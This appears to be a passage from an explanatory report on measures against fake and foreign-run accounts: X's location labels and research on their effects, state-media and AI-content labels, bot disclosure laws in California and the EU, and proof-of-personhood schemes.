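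If someone says they are writing from Ohio but the platform shows another country, that is fairly strong evidence that the claim is false. It is much weaker evidence against someone who says only that they are American, since millions of Americans live abroad. A matching country is little evidence that an account is genuine, because accounts in a domestic campaign would also show the right country.

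### Whether the feature changed anyone's behaviour

In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that had claimed a US location before X began showing account locations. X listed half of them as abroad and half as in the United States. The researchers compared the change in each half's activity, from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after it, so that events affecting everyone on X would cancel out.

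Accounts that X listed as located abroad posted 13.1 percent less than they would have had they followed the same trend as other accounts. The change depended heavily on the accounts' location.

| Location X displayed | Accounts | Change in posts and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% (not significant) |
| South America | 254 | −4.7% (not significant) |
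| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% |
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% (not significant) |

The researchers read the pattern as a sign that the feature mainly restrained people who had lied, because they think an American is more likely to have moved to Canada or Europe than to Africa or Asia. This inference is plausible but indirect. Accounts shown in Africa or Asia may also have received more hostility, whether or not their owners had lied. Replies pointing out a mismatch increased, though they remained rare.

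The average number of reposts and replies per post changed by −1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −6.7 to +4.6, so readers probably did not lose much interest in the posts themselves. Total engagement fell by 14.2 percent because there were fewer posts. X's head of product said people had used the feature over 360 million times, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*. But the information is on the profile page, which people usually do not open before replying to or reposting a message.

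For a user under attack, the change in replies matters more. The accounts that X listed as based abroad sent 10.3 percent fewer replies to people in the United States and 16.9 percent fewer toxic ones. Their replies to people elsewhere did not change significantly. If fake accounts wrote a quarter of the replies in a thread and all of them cut back by 10.3 percent, their share would fall to about 23 percent, which would hardly change how the thread looked.

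Before the launch, the accounts X identified as based abroad had posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotion and misleading content than the others, but no more left-leaning or right-leaning content. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the feature constrains cross-border fraud at least as much as foreign political influence. X had also suspended 3.0 percent of these accounts, compared with 0.3 percent of the others. The researchers couldn't tell when the suspensions happened, so they may explain some of the decline. Foreign campaigns evidently continued on X. Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that the platform suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia in October 2026.

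#### The risk to people who need anonymity

Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) argues that showing account locations endangers journalists and activists who have fled their countries. Exiles can display a wider region instead of a country but apparently can't hide their location completely. The organisation wants X to turn the feature off or let people opt out. An opt-out would protect exiles but would also let campaigns easily avoid exposure. If readers came to treat hidden locations as suspicious, campaigns would benefit less from opting out, but exiles would fall under suspicion too.

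Chinese platforms have displayed users' locations for longer, with mixed results. Chuai and colleagues cite research on the social network Weibo, which found that users took part less in discussions about other provinces and received more replies insulting their region. Experiments on three Chinese platforms found less cyberbullying, apparently because people cared more about how they came across.

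### Whether readers notice labels

Twitter placed its state-media label next to posts, but in small grey text. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025) tested that design on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. Participants rated the accuracy of claims in 16 tweets, six of them from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The study randomly varied whether the newspaper's tweets carried a state-media tag, false tweets carried a fact-check label, or no tweets carried labels.

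On a scale from 1 to 4, the newspaper's false claims scored 1.92 without a label, 1.96 with a state-media tag and 1.73 with a fact-check label. Of those who saw a state-media tag, 15 to 31 percent correctly remembered it, compared with 52 percent for the fact-check label. The share who really noticed the tag was probably lower, because 11 percent of people who saw no labels also reported remembering a state-media tag. The tags seemed to make false claims more believable to participants who said they trusted state media, though this analysis was unplanned.

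Studies of actual sharing are more encouraging. Liang, Zhu and Li (2023), in *The Effects of Flagging Propaganda Sources on News Sharing*, analysed 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts and found that people shared them less after Twitter added labels. Engadget's *Facebook's 'state-controlled media' labels appear to reduce engagement* describes a study in which sharing of labelled posts fell by 34 percent and likes by 46 percent. People may avoid passing on a government's message even if the label doesn't change what they believe. But before-and-after comparisons like these can't easily separate the label's effect from the effects of other changes, such as a platform recommending the outlets less.

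In the same Facebook research, people noticed the labels much more often after being told about them and tested on their meaning, so labels and training may work better together. Labels also help readers only while platforms keep them. In April 2023, Twitter removed all its state-media labels shortly after attaching one to the American broadcaster NPR.

### What labels on AI content do to everything else

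Labels for AI-made images seem to work better, perhaps because "AI-generated" is easier to understand than "state-affiliated". Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

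Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09, or slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The researchers call this an implied authenticity effect, in which people who have seen warnings on some images take a missing warning as a sign that an image is real.

Among unlabelled images, trust rose by 0.024 for real photographs, where extra trust is a benefit. It rose by 0.011 for AI images, a change that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to settle whether labelling some images makes people trust unlabelled fakes more.

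*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling some content made the rest seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. Seeing labels made people think an unlabelled image was more likely to be genuine, but this was cancelled out because it also made them more suspicious of images in general.

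#### When partial labelling helps the fakes

No platform can label every fake, so what matters is the share it does label. Let *c* be that share. Labelling raises total belief in fakes if

(1 − *c*) × gain for each unlabelled fake > *c* × loss for each labelled fake

With a loss of 0.091 and a gain of 0.019, a labelling scheme would do more harm than good if it covered less than about 17 percent of fakes. With the smaller gain of 0.011, the threshold would be about 11 percent. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not make this calculation, and their participants saw labels on half of the AI images. People may infer less from a missing label where labels are rarer, so the real threshold is probably lower.

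Trusting unlabelled accounts more is sometimes reasonable. In a forum where 5 percent of accounts are fake, labels that identified 60 percent of the fakes would cut the chance that an unlabelled account is fake to about 2 percent. But a voluntary bot label identifies almost none of the deceptive accounts. Weather bots and news feeds would carry it, and the chance that any other account is fake would stay at about 5 percent. Readers who took a missing label as a sign of a real person would trust hidden bots more, without the benefit of seeing other fakes labelled. The experiments used images, so applying their results to accounts is an inference.

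#### Labels on text

Campaigns in comment threads mostly use text, and labels seem to have less effect on text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested labelled policy messages on 1,601 Americans. Most people believed the label, but it did not make the messages less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 3,861 British adults, an AI label made a news article seem less accurate but did not reduce support for the policy it discussed.

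An AI label could still help against a fake crowd if it stopped readers from counting the author as another person who holds the crowd's view. Neither study asked participants what they thought most people believed, so researchers have yet to test this effect, which matters most here.

### What the law requires

California's bot law took effect on 1 July 2019 (Menaldo, *I Am Robot*, 2019). *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (California Legislature) prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The ban applies only when all these conditions are met, so a bot that spreads anger about a foreign war may well be legal if no sale or election is involved. A bill to strengthen the law, *Assembly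 Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets broader rules. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and makers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains. Article 50 also requires disclosure of deepfakes, and of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

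According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the substance of these duties. The regulation gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August a grace period until 2 December 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The EU's code of practice on marking and labelling content is voluntary.

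California's separate AI Transparency Act has been in effect since 2 August 2026. According to Ungovr, a site that tracks such laws, further duties for hosting platforms begin on 1 January 2027.

#### Why hidden operators can ignore these rules

A bank will obey a law requiring it to disclose that its customer-service chatbot is automated, because regulators can find the bank. Covert campaigns already use invented names, break platform rules and often operate from another country, so breaking a disclosure law adds little risk. Authorities would also have to identify the operators before fining them, and the journalists, platforms and detection firms that found the campaigns described earlier often couldn't do that.

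Marks in AI output have a similar weakness. An operator can run an open model without marking its output, and a screenshot of an image may not keep the information attached to the original file. None of these rules covers a paid employee who types every comment by hand.

The rules are still useful against people within reach of the law. A domestic marketing agency has to consider the legal risk of selling bot comments before an election, and a client can no longer call the practice a grey area. AI companies that mark their output by default will also catch careless operators, and many operators are careless, such as the people who pasted one sentence 200 times under a German news post.

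### Proof of personhood and identity checks

A platform could instead make people prove they are real before they post. The simplest way is to check identity documents. Proof of personhood is a less intrusive idea, in which a trusted body or a cryptographic system confirms that an account belongs to one unique person without telling the platform who that person is.

The best argument for requiring a different living person behind every account is that it would make campaigns more expensive. A phone verification for X costs about ten cents, but under this requirement a campaign would have to recruit or pay a person for each account. An employee who runs ten personas could run only one. Readers could also judge more confidently how many people are commenting in a thread, which they can't do with any of the labels above.

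However, people can sell or lend their identities, as clickworkers already sell their likes, and a verified person can still lie about their opinions or their employer. Identity checks in one country also do little if a campaign can register accounts in another. The objection about exiles applies even more strongly to identity documents, because a platform that stores them can leak them or hand them to a government. People without identity documents would lose access.

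Making the check optional would avoid excluding anyone, but it would bring back the problem of partial labelling, because real people who declined it would look like bots. The case for a check is strongest where the purpose is to count participants, as in an online petition or a city's consultation on closing a street. There, one person posing as fifty directly distorts the count, and people who need anonymity can still argue their case elsewhere.
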